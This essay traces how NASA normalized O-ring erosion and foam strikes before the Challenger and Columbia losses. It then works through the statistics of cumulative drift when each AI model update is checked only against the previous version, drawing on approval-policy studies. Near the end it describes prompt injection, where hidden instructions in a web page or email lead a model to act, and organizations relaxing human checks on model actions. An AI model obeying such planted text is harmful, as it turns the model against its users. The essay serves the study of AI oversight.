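# Normalization of deviance in AI updates: how to review successive versions so that small changes do not add up unnoticed

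## What the Challenger and Columbia investigations found

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the term in a 1996 book about the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied it again in *Report Volume I* (2003), after NASA lost a second Shuttle and a second crew of seven.

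Normalization of deviance matters for anything that changes in small, separately approved steps, as AI systems do when developers replace one version of a model with the next. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one can approve every change and still end up with a model very different from the first. Something similar happened twice in the Shuttle program, with a different component each time, and investigators could trace both cases almost decision by decision.

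The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, an External Tank of liquid propellant, and two solid-fuel boosters. It first flew in April 1981, and after four test flights NASA declared it "operational". Critics disliked that word because it suggested airline-like routine, according to the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The commission is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers.

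### The O-rings, 1977 to 1986

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At the joints between segments, which NASA called field joints, two rubber O-rings held in the burning gas, with a layer of putty in front of them. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary one. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

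Engineers found a problem with the booster joint before the shuttle's first flight. In a 1977 test, they filled a booster case with pressurized water and saw the two sides of the joint bend apart, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted they would close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the bending mattered and later disputed Marshall's measurements of it. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall were still planning a referee test to settle the dispute over the measurements.

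NASA also had to classify the joint on its Critical Items List, which ranked components by what would happen if they failed. Criticality 1 meant that one failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R meant that the part had a backup that would also have to fail. NASA listed the joint as 1R in November 1980, even though, according to the entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once pressure had passed about 40 percent of the expected maximum. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that it might not and moved the joint to Criticality 1. The program's rules required such systems to survive at least one failure, so NASA needed a waiver, a recorded permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, days before the next launch.

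The two investigations disagree about how the joint's classification changed. The Columbia board wrote that NASA later "demoted" the joint from Criticality 1 to 1-R, but the documents that the Rogers Commission reproduced show that the formal classification changed from 1R to 1 and stayed there. Marshall and Thiokol nevertheless kept writing 1R on most of their problem reports, and one tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident. The practical effect was much the same as a demotion, because managers kept trusting a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on.

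The first in-flight O-ring damage occurred on the second shuttle mission, STS-2, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. No field joint on any booster recovered later showed deeper erosion. NASA did not discuss the damage at the top-level review before the next flight or assign it a tracking number.

O-ring erosion became a formal topic only after two joints were damaged on flight 41-B in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. Marshall relied on that margin of about five percent when it recorded that the erosion was no constraint on future launches. NASA headquarters approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Later reviews repeatedly used this reasoning.

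Meanwhile, a safety check was probably making the joint problems worse. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joint to test for leaks. Starting with 41-B, the tenth flight, they raised the pressure from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. The higher pressure could punch holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the O-ring through each hole. Field joints had shown one anomaly in the first nine flights, but from the tenth onward more than half the missions had one. Thiokol and NASA witnesses told the Rogers Commission that they had understood the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it made the leak test more reliable.

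Two flights in 1985 had worse seal damage than any earlier flight. In January, flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest yet. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat affected a secondary ring. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall received Thiokol's 18-page analysis, which mentioned the cold, but Headquarters received only a single chart with no reference to temperature.

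Then in June, engineers opened a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the case, from flight 51-B, flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and the secondary ring had eroded too. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, the constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient grounds to conclude it would not recur. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. When asked what the constraint had required of him, he said he had to check whether the latest observation was "within our experience base".

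Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memorandum of 31 July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed Headquarters on every known case of damage and recommended speeding up work on a fix while continuing to fly. In December, Marshall asked for problems that had been open for more than six months to be closed, and Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problem while its engineers were still trying to solve it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it." An entry of 23 January 1986 recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a clerical error and that he had meant to keep the problem open, but as a result Challenger's readiness review showed no open constraint.

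Challenger launched five days later, with the joints at about 31 degrees. The night before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against flying below 53 degrees, but their managers reversed that advice. The Commission found that the flight record linked joint damage to cold, but nobody had done the analysis before the launch. A joint between the two lower segments of the right booster failed, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

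### The foam, 1981 to 2003

The External Tank held propellant at several hundred degrees below zero, so it was covered in insulating foam to keep ice from forming. The specification allowed essentially no debris from the tank's critical areas, because the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, debris damaged the orbiter so badly that technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers said they would have struggled to clear the Shuttle for launch if they had known this would happen. The Shuttle kept flying, and over its life the orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

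The largest pieces of foam tended to come from the left bipod ramp, a wedge, shaped by hand, near the struts that held the orbiter to the tank. When foam came off there, NASA normally declared an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant a named office had to solve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew.

| Flight | Date | Foam lost from the left bipod ramp | NASA's response |
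|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly; closure after tile repairs, with no fix to the foam |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a larger hole in the tank's foam | In-Flight Anomaly; closure on a theory of trapped gas |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies; one office closed its own as an "accepted flight risk", the other as no safety issue |
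| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action" only |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | The piece that struck Columbia's wing | In-Flight Anomaly, after the event |

Between these events, NASA began describing foam loss in milder terms. In 1990 reviewers began to treat foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long repairs took between flights. In early 1992, for the first time, a Shuttle launched while the previous flight's foam anomaly was still open. By 1993 NASA was calling foam debris "in-family" in its closing paperwork. NASA defined an in-family problem as one "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". Foam loss fit that definition only loosely, because engineers still could not explain why only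 the left ramp shed foam.

The decision that the Board tied most directly to the accident followed a foam strike in October 2002. A chunk of ramp foam hit one of the boosters and tore a hole about four inches wide in its insulation. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the strike as an In-Flight Anomaly. The program's managers instead assigned an "action" that required the tank's project office to find the cause and report in December. They then let the deadline slip until after two more flights.

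At the readiness review for the first of those flights, the tank project argued that foam had never been a safety problem, that the Shuttle had flown 112 times without serious damage from it, and that the ramp's design had not changed. The last claim was false. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance of no such loss on the next flight. That figure left out several known losses; the Board counted seven in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. The readiness documents for Columbia's final mission do not discuss the October strike. The rules required reviewers to discuss unresolved anomalies, but the strike had been classified only as an action.

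Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. Foam hit its left wing 82 seconds into the flight. Managers declined to have the damage photographed, and the orbiter broke apart on re-entry on 1 February.

### How damage turned into evidence of safety

In chapter 8 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the histories of Challenger and Columbia and found the same sequence in both. It began with a design that did not allow for O-ring erosion or foam strikes on the tiles. Either one violated the specification and was, by NASA's own standard, a sign of danger.

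The turning point came when engineers first accepted the damage. They studied it, concluded that the Shuttle could tolerate it, and applied a temporary fix or accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew. This set a precedent and changed how they interpreted later damage. Once an analysis had predicted some erosion, they saw more erosion as consistent with the prediction, so an observation that had been a violation in 1981 was close to a confirmation by 1984.

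The limit on acceptable damage could then move, because NASA judged new damage against its "experience base", the record of what the Shuttle had survived and engineers had analyzed. Whenever the Shuttle survived worse damage, that damage joined the record and widened the range NASA could accept next time. The Board compared this record to "an elastic waistband". Most of the work that widened the range was sincere engineering, backed by measurements and tests, but the Board judged that the engineers understood what was happening and never understood why.

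The trend was hard to see because reviewers considered incidents one flight at a time and nobody put them in a series. Marshall's director of quality, Wiley Bunn, told the Rogers Commission that his staff already had the O-ring data and that, properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page". Flights without damage also came between the warnings, and each made it look as if the last fix had worked. As far as NASA knew in October 2002, the bipod ramp had not shed foam for ten years.

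Analysis could make even a startling event seem less alarming. After the cold launch of January 1985, engineers reasoned that Florida was unlikely to see such weather again. After the large foam strike of 2002, engineers reasoned that a hit of that size was rare and that this one had not led to disaster.

NASA did ground the fleet, in some cases for months, over cracked parts in a strut assembly and faults in the wiring, which had an obvious link to losing a Shuttle. The Board was therefore describing a process that failed on certain problems because they had already been labeled "acceptable", rather than an agency that was reckless in general.

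### A gamble or a mistake

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, described the O-ring decisions as "a kind of Russian roulette". The Commission adopted his view and found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they had got away with it the last time.

But the Commission mainly emphasized communication and management. It concluded that the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the rings, and did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against launching in the cold or that its engineers still objected. If they had known everything, they would very probably have waited. Mulloy's superiors had never heard of his launch constraint or the six waivers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission argued that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known of the danger and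 failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

Vaughan started from a similar suspicion. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she went to the archives expecting "amoral, calculating managers", but she came away with a different account. In *System Effects*, a later book chapter on both accidents, she writes that managers and engineers followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision to fly made sense to them given their earlier decisions. Because they had obeyed the rules, they were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety, and every safe return strengthened that belief. On her account, flying with damaged parts became normal inside NASA without anyone needing to break a rule or knowingly take a gamble, though it looked deviant to outsiders after the accident.

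The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan. It objected to the comparison with Russian roulette because a player of that game realizes that he may be about to die, and NASA's staff did not see their choices that way. The board's agreement is weaker support for her view than it looks, since Vaughan worked on its staff and chapter 8 of its report follows her theory closely.

The Rogers record supports Vaughan on one point. The Commission found that the August 1985 briefing gave Headquarters the history of the damage in enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight. The flights continued anyway, so better communication alone would not obviously have saved Challenger. But the same record complicates her claim about rules, because NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to the program's managers and Marshall did not report this one. Not everyone shared the belief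 by 1985, either. Boisjoly did not, and neither did the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling, who told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. The Board found no comparable record of rising concern about foam, so Columbia arguably fits Vaughan's theory better than Challenger, the case she built it on.

The difference affects which remedy will work. If managers gamble knowingly, an organization can replace them and demand franker reports. After Challenger, Vaughan notes, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, and the pattern recurred with different people. Reviewers who sincerely believe that a system is safe will approve it, so the remedy has to change what the review requires them to examine.

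Vaughan's theory also includes production pressure and structural secrecy. Under production pressure from schedules and budgets, NASA would halt flights for a clear threat to the vehicle but not to study an ambiguous problem that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate. Structural secrecy occurs when an organization's structure keeps the people who oversee a problem from seeing how serious it is, even though no one means to conceal anything. Senior reviewers at NASA depended on the project groups for data and analysis, so they received the groups' conclusion that the damage was acceptable along with the data.

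### Two kinds of review

In previous-version review, a reviewer approves an update by comparing it with the version it replaces. In fixed-reference review, the reviewer instead compares it with a version or limit that stays the same across updates.

When Mulloy asked whether the latest damage was within the experience base, he was doing something close to previous-version review. He compared each flight with the whole accepted record, not only with the flight before, but every approval added to that record, so the limit moved with the approvals. A fixed-reference review would have checked whether hot gas had touched the O-rings, which the design did not allow. STS-2 in 1981, 41-B and every other flight with erosion would have failed that test, regardless of the damage on earlier flights.

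No later field joint eroded more deeply than the one on STS-2, so a reviewer who watched only for deeper erosion there would have found nothing getting worse. But damage became more frequent, gas began to leak past the primary ring, and the erosion that NASA was prepared to accept rose from none to 0.090 inches.

NASA did have fixed limits. The requirement that the joint survive one failure dated from 1977, and NASA waived it in 1983. The ban on debris from the tank predated the first launch, and Shuttle flights violated it for more than twenty years.

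## How approval against the previous version lets change accumulate

NASA's limits shifted because engineers and managers changed how they interpreted the damage. When reviewers compare each version of an AI system only with the previous one, the system can shift just as far even if their interpretation never changes, because the approval rule limits each change but not the total.

Suppose a reviewer compares each update with the version it replaces and rejects the update if it is worse on some measure by more than a tolerance, *e*. After *n* approvals, the current version can be worse than the original by as much as *n* × *e*, even if every measurement is perfect and the reviewer never bends the rule. The total change from the original is the cumulative drift. A tolerance of only half a percentage point allows up to 6 points of drift over 12 updates and 12 points over 24.

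Better testing does not remove this allowance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a paper on AI systems that modify themselves, adds up the loss from every accepted update in a proof and splits each into the part within the tolerance and any excess. A sound statistical test keeps the expected excess small, but the part within the tolerance can still be as large as *e* for every update that passes.

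Small changes can also add up in the reviewer's favour. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It proves that if every accepted change must beat the current version by some positive margin, the total gain over the original is very probably at least the sum of those margins. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, likewise require each change to improve strictly on the current version. Their guarantee covers only one declared measure, though, and the rule would block an update that closes a security hole without changing the measured score. Reviewers who want to accept such updates need to allow some tolerance, and then they have to deal with how the tolerated changes add up across versions.

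### Twelve updates of half a point

The violation rate is the share of test prompts on which a model does something its specification forbids. If a model's violation rate starts at 2.0 percent and rises by 0.5 percentage points in each of 12 updates, it ends at 8.0 percent, four times the original rate.

A reviewer sees only a sample of prompts, so luck affects every measured rate. To tell two rates apart, the reviewer needs roughly *N* prompts per version, where

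$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true violation rates. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent in a test that looks only for worsening. The 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of catching a real worsening of that size, which statisticians call its power.

The formula gives about 10,900 prompts per version for the first update, from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, and about 160 for the whole change, from 2.0 to 8.0 percent. The number of prompts needed falls with the square of the size of the change, so a change 12 times as large would need 1/144 as many if nothing else differed. It actually needs about 1/68 as many, because estimates of higher violation rates are also noisier.

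Suppose the reviewer can run at most 1,000 fresh prompts per version in each comparison, and approves an update unless the test shows a significant worsening.

| Comparison | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| First update against the original (2.0% to 2.5%) | 19% |
| Twelfth update against the eleventh (7.5% to 8.0%) | 11% |
| At least one flag in the 12 step-by-step comparisons | 83% |
| At least one flag in 12 comparisons when nothing has changed | 46% |
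| Fourth update against the original (2.0% to 4.0%) | 84% |
| Twelfth update against the original (2.0% to 8.0%) | Over 99.9% |

Although the reviewer has an 83 percent chance of seeing at least one flag, they should expect only between one and two on average over the whole series, and a model that never changed would produce at least one nearly half the time. A careful reviewer who gets a flag will probably repeat the test with new prompts, and the repeat will raise no flag more than 80 percent of the time, even though the worsening is real. The reviewer can then dismiss the first flag as noise, much as each Shuttle flight without damage made the last O-ring warning look like a problem already dealt with.

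Comparing each version with the original also produces false alarms, at the same 5 percent rate per test. But real drift from the original grows with every update, so later tests are more likely to detect it.

A reviewer who has kept only the step-by-step results could try to recover the total by adding the 12 measured changes together, but the errors accumulate too. With 1,000 prompts per version each time, that sum has a standard error of about 3.4 points. One direct comparison of the last version with the first has a standard error of about 1.0 point, at a twelfth of the cost. (Control charts pool the evidence from many versions in a more efficient way, again by measuring against a fixed target.)

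The figure of 10,900 assumes different prompts for each version. Running both versions on the same prompts can require far fewer, since only the prompts on which they behave differently give information about the change. In the best case, where the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 0.5 percent of prompts, roughly 1,350 shared prompts give the same statistical power. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) calculates how much labelling this saves when people have to label the correct answers. In experiments on classifiers, audits that required any labels used a median of 327, against 2,906 for an auditor who labelled all sampled traffic. The proofs do not cover open-ended text that a judge has to grade, so the saving for a chatbot is less certain. Measuring each step more precisely will not stop the drift if the reviewer has already decided that a half-point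 change is tolerable.

### No detected harm

The reviewer in the example approves any update that the test does not flag. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes this "no detected harm" rule from a non-inferiority test, in which the developer has to show that any worsening is smaller than the tolerance. A smaller and noisier test makes approval easier under the "no detected harm" rule but harder under non-inferiority.

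Their simulation divided a model's performance into 32 separate areas, called slices, with 512 test examples in each. They made the new version slightly worse than the tolerance allowed in one slice. The "no detected harm" rule released this version in 99.7 percent of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6 percent. The number of slices contributed to the gap. To avoid false alarms across 32 slices, the "no detected harm" rule requires stronger evidence of harm in each one, so it is more likely to miss real harm in a single slice.

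Non-inferiority testing requires many test examples. In the running example, with 1,000 prompts per version and a tolerance of 0.5 points, a new version identical to the old one would have only a 20 percent chance of approval. The reviewer would need about 9,700 prompts per version to raise that chance to 80 percent. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with a real dataset of handwritten digits, which had 35 to 37 test examples per class. Their test rejected every update, including some from a second round of training that had improved average accuracy.

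Even if a reviewer can pay for all the data, and a non-inferiority test shows that each of 12 losses was smaller than the tolerance, the losses still add up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and list some possible policies, without testing them. A reviewer could compare every release with a fixed reference, set a target for the whole sequence, or keep a cumulative tolerance budget. For instance, three approvals at a tolerance of 0.5 points each would use up a budget of 1.5 points, and after that the reviewer could approve only updates that showed no worsening.

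### Bio-creep in medical algorithms

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. Drug developers often run non-inferiority trials to show that a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If every trial uses the most recently approved treatment as its comparison, quality can decline from one approval to the next.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same thing would happen to medical algorithms, which a manufacturer can change far more quickly than a drug. The question was practical because the US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers deploy some updates under a plan agreed in advance. Quality can fall without any manufacturer intending harm, for example if a company wants a cheaper model that uses fewer inputs, or repeatedly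 fits its model too closely to its training data.

Their approval rule, which they call acceptability, uses more than one measure. For a diagnostic algorithm, the measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies as sick, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. An update is acceptable relative to a reference version if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than the tolerance on any other.

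A developer can still make the algorithm worse under this rule by trading the measures against each other, even though requiring every update to improve something sounds stricter than a bare tolerance. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Both pass with a tolerance of 5 points, but together they leave the algorithm 1.25 points worse on both measures.

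Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies. Under Reset, which is previous-version review, the reviewer tests each candidate against the currently approved model. Under Baseline, which is fixed-reference review, the reviewer tests each candidate against the first approved model. For comparison, they also ran Blind, which approves every update, and Fixed, which approves none.

Two further policies, BAC and BABR, are designed to control errors over a long series of approvals. BAC (Bad Approval Count) keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time below a set limit. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to *any* model approved earlier, so a slow decline counts as an error even when each step looked fine.

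Comparing a candidate with many earlier models would normally create many chances for a wrong approval. BAC handles this by gate-keeping. It tests the candidate against the approved models in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, a candidate would have to pass the test against the first model that should have stopped it, so the reviewer does not have to make each test stricter as the list grows.

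The policies also use alpha-investing, which treats the permitted rate of false approvals (alpha, in statistics) as a budget. Testing a new candidate uses up some of it. Under BAC, that amount is restored once the test leaves the time window. If the window were infinitely long, nothing would be restored, and eventually no update could pass.

BABR, short for Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios, also rewards the developer with more budget whenever a model proves better than the last "benchmark", a model that had proved better than the benchmark before it. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approval alone because a developer could then earn budget by switching back and forth between two models, each acceptable relative to the other.

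They ran every scenario 50 times with a tolerance of 5 points. Reset and Baseline used tests with a 5 percent false-approval rate, and BAC and BABR had a limit of 0.2 over a window of 15 time points. In the first scenario, the developer submitted models over 200 time points that kept trading one measure against the other, as described above. In the second, which lasted 100 time points, the submitted models improved for 15 time points, then alternately declined and improved for ten time points each.

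| Policy | Compares each candidate with | Gradual decline: final sensitivity / specificity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; keeps the first model | 0.788 / 0.787 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing; approves everything | Not reported | 0.711 / 0.712 |
| Reset | The current model | 0.715 / 0.719 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Baseline | The first approved model | 0.779 / 0.778 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
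| BAC | Every approved model | 0.778 / 0.781 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| BABR | Every approved model | 0.777 / 0.782 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

In the gradual decline, Reset lost about 7 points on both measures, more than the tolerance would have allowed in a single comparison with the original. It approved fewer than nine updates on average in 200 time points, so a policy can reject most of the updates a developer submits and still let quality decline. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost about one point.

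The extra control slows down good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose every submission improved both measures by 4 points, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 0.80, but BAC and BABR took longer to get there. Averaged over the run, sensitivity was 0.753 under BAC, 0.757 under BABR, 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind. (The paper's text claims a 4 percent gap between the final models under BABR and Reset, which its own table of results does not bear out.)

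Balachandran has since extended the idea of an error budget to an unlimited series of updates. Each audit's share of the budget is inversely proportional to the square of its place in the series, so the total stays finite however many updates follow. Balachandran says that this rules out bio-creep, but it does so only in the narrow sense that no audit is likely to certify an update as within tolerance when it is not. If 12 updates in a row each worsen the violation rate by 0.4 points, and the tolerance is 0.5 points, all 12 certificates are correct even though the model is 4.8 points worse. BAC prevents this by comparing each candidate with every approved model, so, testing errors aside, any candidate it approves is at most one tolerance worse than the best of them.

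### Why a fixed baseline is not enough

A review seems to need more than a comparison with the first approved model, although that might appear to be enough from the gradual decline alone. In the rise-and-fall scenario, Baseline ended about 5 points below Reset, and its average performance over the run was barely better than that of approving everything.

The first model in that scenario scored about 0.70 on both measures, and after 15 rounds of improvement the approved model scored about 0.80. A reviewer who still compared candidates only with the first model then had no grounds to refuse one at 0.72, even though it scored 0.08 lower than the model doctors and patients already had.

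Reset did best here. It protected the gains because a fall from 0.80 was large enough to show up against the current model. A reviewer may therefore need to compare each new version with a fixed reference to guard against slow decline, and also with the current version to guard against sudden loss of earlier gains.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built a system for reviewing updates to medical AI that compares each new version with both a fixed reference and the last released version. One of their demonstrations used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by how closely its outline overlapped with an expert's, on a test set that never changed. The fixed reference scored 0.726. Each new version had to score at least 0.676 and no lower than the last one released.

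After the system released a version that scored 0.742, the next five candidates scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. All five were well above the fixed floor and would have passed if that were the only test. The system rejected them because they scored lower than the last release.

Afdideh and colleagues then tested the effect of allowing some tolerance in the comparison with the last release. Once the tolerance exceeded about 0.019, all five rejections became approvals. The first candidate passed and became the new reference, the second was only 0.009 below it, and each later candidate was also within the tolerance of the version approved before it. The final version was 0.044 below the 0.742 release, more than twice the tolerance, but still above the floor. These were retrospective runs with illustrative thresholds, and the differences between versions were small compared with the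 variation between patients. Still, they show small declines accumulating in an actual series of retrained models, whereas Feng and colleagues had to invent their series.

It also shows a gap in the two-comparison approach. If a candidate is allowed to be even slightly worse than the current version, gains can still wear away in small steps until the model reaches the fixed limit. Comparing candidates with the best earlier version as well as the current one closes most of that gap. BAC does this automatically because the best earlier version is always on its list.

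Afdideh and colleagues' other demonstration, a model that predicts sepsis, shows that another rule can override a fixed reference. The reference had a sensitivity of 0.723, with a tolerance of 0.015. In a sequence that the researchers engineered to trigger every kind of decision, the system sent a version with a sensitivity of 0.702 to human reviewers because it was too far below the reference. The next version scored lower still, at 0.697, but the system approved it while raising an alarm about the model already in use. Afdideh and colleagues note that a simpler configuration, with only the safety floor and the fixed reference, would have sent this version to human reviewers too.

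### When the population changes

Feng and colleagues assumed that the patient population stays the same over time, and acknowledged how much depends on this. When they simulated a population in which the ranking of models kept changing, a candidate that was worse on average could look better at the moment of testing, and BAC sometimes approved it. The final model then had a sensitivity of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 if the reviewer had kept the first model. They also concluded that no automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without holding back good updates, and suggested that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years.

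*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses populations that change over time. Its method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and shifts weight towards those with the lowest recent losses (numerical penalties for wrong predictions). The algorithm may also abstain, which in a hospital could mean referring the patient to a human expert, and each abstention incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes by no more than a known amount between consecutive time points, the method can be set to keep the average loss below the abstention penalty plus a chosen margin.

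No single strategy did well in all four simulated settings. Repeated testing against a fixed standard worked when the population was stable, but worked badly when Feng shifted the population each time a new model passed the test. The version of learning-to-approve that chose from 12 strategies matched or beat the best single strategy in every setting.

Feng also used two sets of real records. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital data covering 2009 to 2019. Without updates, its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Another model predicted the star rating of online reviews from their text. A version trained on reviews from January 2008 and never updated was off by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars later. Feng concluded that locking the original algorithm is not safe either, because its performance can still drift.

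A reference version that never changes can therefore become a weaker standard. Suppose the original model in the running example had a violation rate of 2 percent when it was new, and users have since found ways of asking that raise it to 5 percent on current prompts. A new version that also scores 5 percent would pass a comparison with the original but fail a fixed limit of, say, 3 percent on the violation rate. A reviewer who tests both versions only on the old prompts may miss the increase, since the original still scores 2 percent there.

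Learning-to-approve includes a limit of this kind. It excludes any model whose loss might plausibly exceed the loss from abstaining by more than a small margin, however well that model compares with the others. This works because abstaining is always possible and its loss is known. A hospital can abstain by sending a patient to a doctor, but a company whose model answers many kinds of requests would find it hard to assign a single loss to declining them.

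## Whether the comparison with the Shuttle fits AI updates

The Shuttle's O-rings and the simulated medical algorithms went wrong in different ways. NASA kept the same basic design for the booster joint but became willing to accept more and more damage. In the simulations, the tolerance stayed at 5 points while the algorithm got worse. These problems call for different remedies, but comparing AI with the Shuttle makes them easy to confuse.

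Suppose a developer limits its model's violation rate to 3 percent, and a version measures 4 percent. The reviewers judge the excess harmless and grant a waiver, and nothing bad happens. The next version also measures 4 percent, and by the one after that nobody asks for a waiver, because everyone now treats 4 percent as normal. A year later someone raises the limit to 5 percent to match practice. The model's behaviour has not changed. More test prompts would not have helped, since everyone knew the violation rate. The developer needed a rule that kept the limit at 3 percent and made each exception visible.

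In the earlier example of 12 updates, by contrast, the tolerance never changed and every reviewer followed it, so a ban on exceptions would not have helped. The reviewers needed to compare each update with a fixed reference.

Both faults can occur at once. Suppose the developer checks every version against a limit of 3 percent, and the rate rises from 2 percent by half a point per update. The third update measures 3.5 percent. The reviewers notice that this is only half a point worse than the version they approved last time, so they raise the limit to 4 percent. Two updates later they raise it again. The check detects the problem both times, but the reviewers also need a rule about who may change the limit and on what grounds.

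Other things changed in the Shuttle program besides NASA's standard. The leak test changed, and Vaughan points out that design changes and unpredictable flight conditions led to anomalies on many parts on every mission. Still, NASA's idea of acceptable damage changed much more than the depth of the field-joint erosion did.

### The case for the comparison

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most capable AI systems are prone to drift towards failure, however capable those systems become. They draw four mechanisms from the Challenger launch, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and see the same mechanisms in AI companies.

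One factor is production pressure. Companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China, so any test that might delay a release looks like a disadvantage. Another is false assurance from prior success. If a model passes its evaluations and its release causes no visible harm, the developer takes this as proof that both were sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information, so a worrying test result may never reach the person who decides on the release. Finally, Barkett and colleagues describe an erosion of independent oversight, in which AI companies define, run and enforce the evaluations meant to restrain them.

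Some of the evidence for the comparison is thin. Barkett and colleagues write that people who urge caution about AI now have to prove their case, as they did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this claim were published between 2014 and 2018, before most of the releases in question, and discuss AI races in largely theoretical terms. They also claim that AI combines mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the older cases. But Vaughan found both production pressure and structural secrecy at NASA, and Barkett and colleagues' own account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance.

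The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in a December 2025 essay, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He is concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and a model that reads them obeys. He argues that companies know a model's output is unreliable but let it trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they relax their precautions or stop having a person check. He writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

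Rehberger describes a standard that shifts as people let a model do more with less supervision, even though the model may be exactly as unreliable as before. To catch this, a reviewer needs to compare the permissions and human checks around each version as well as the models themselves. A company's clean record is also weaker evidence than NASA's was, because every Shuttle launch tested the O-rings, while a company that has suffered no successful attack may not have attracted a serious attacker yet.

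### Where AI updates differ from the Shuttle

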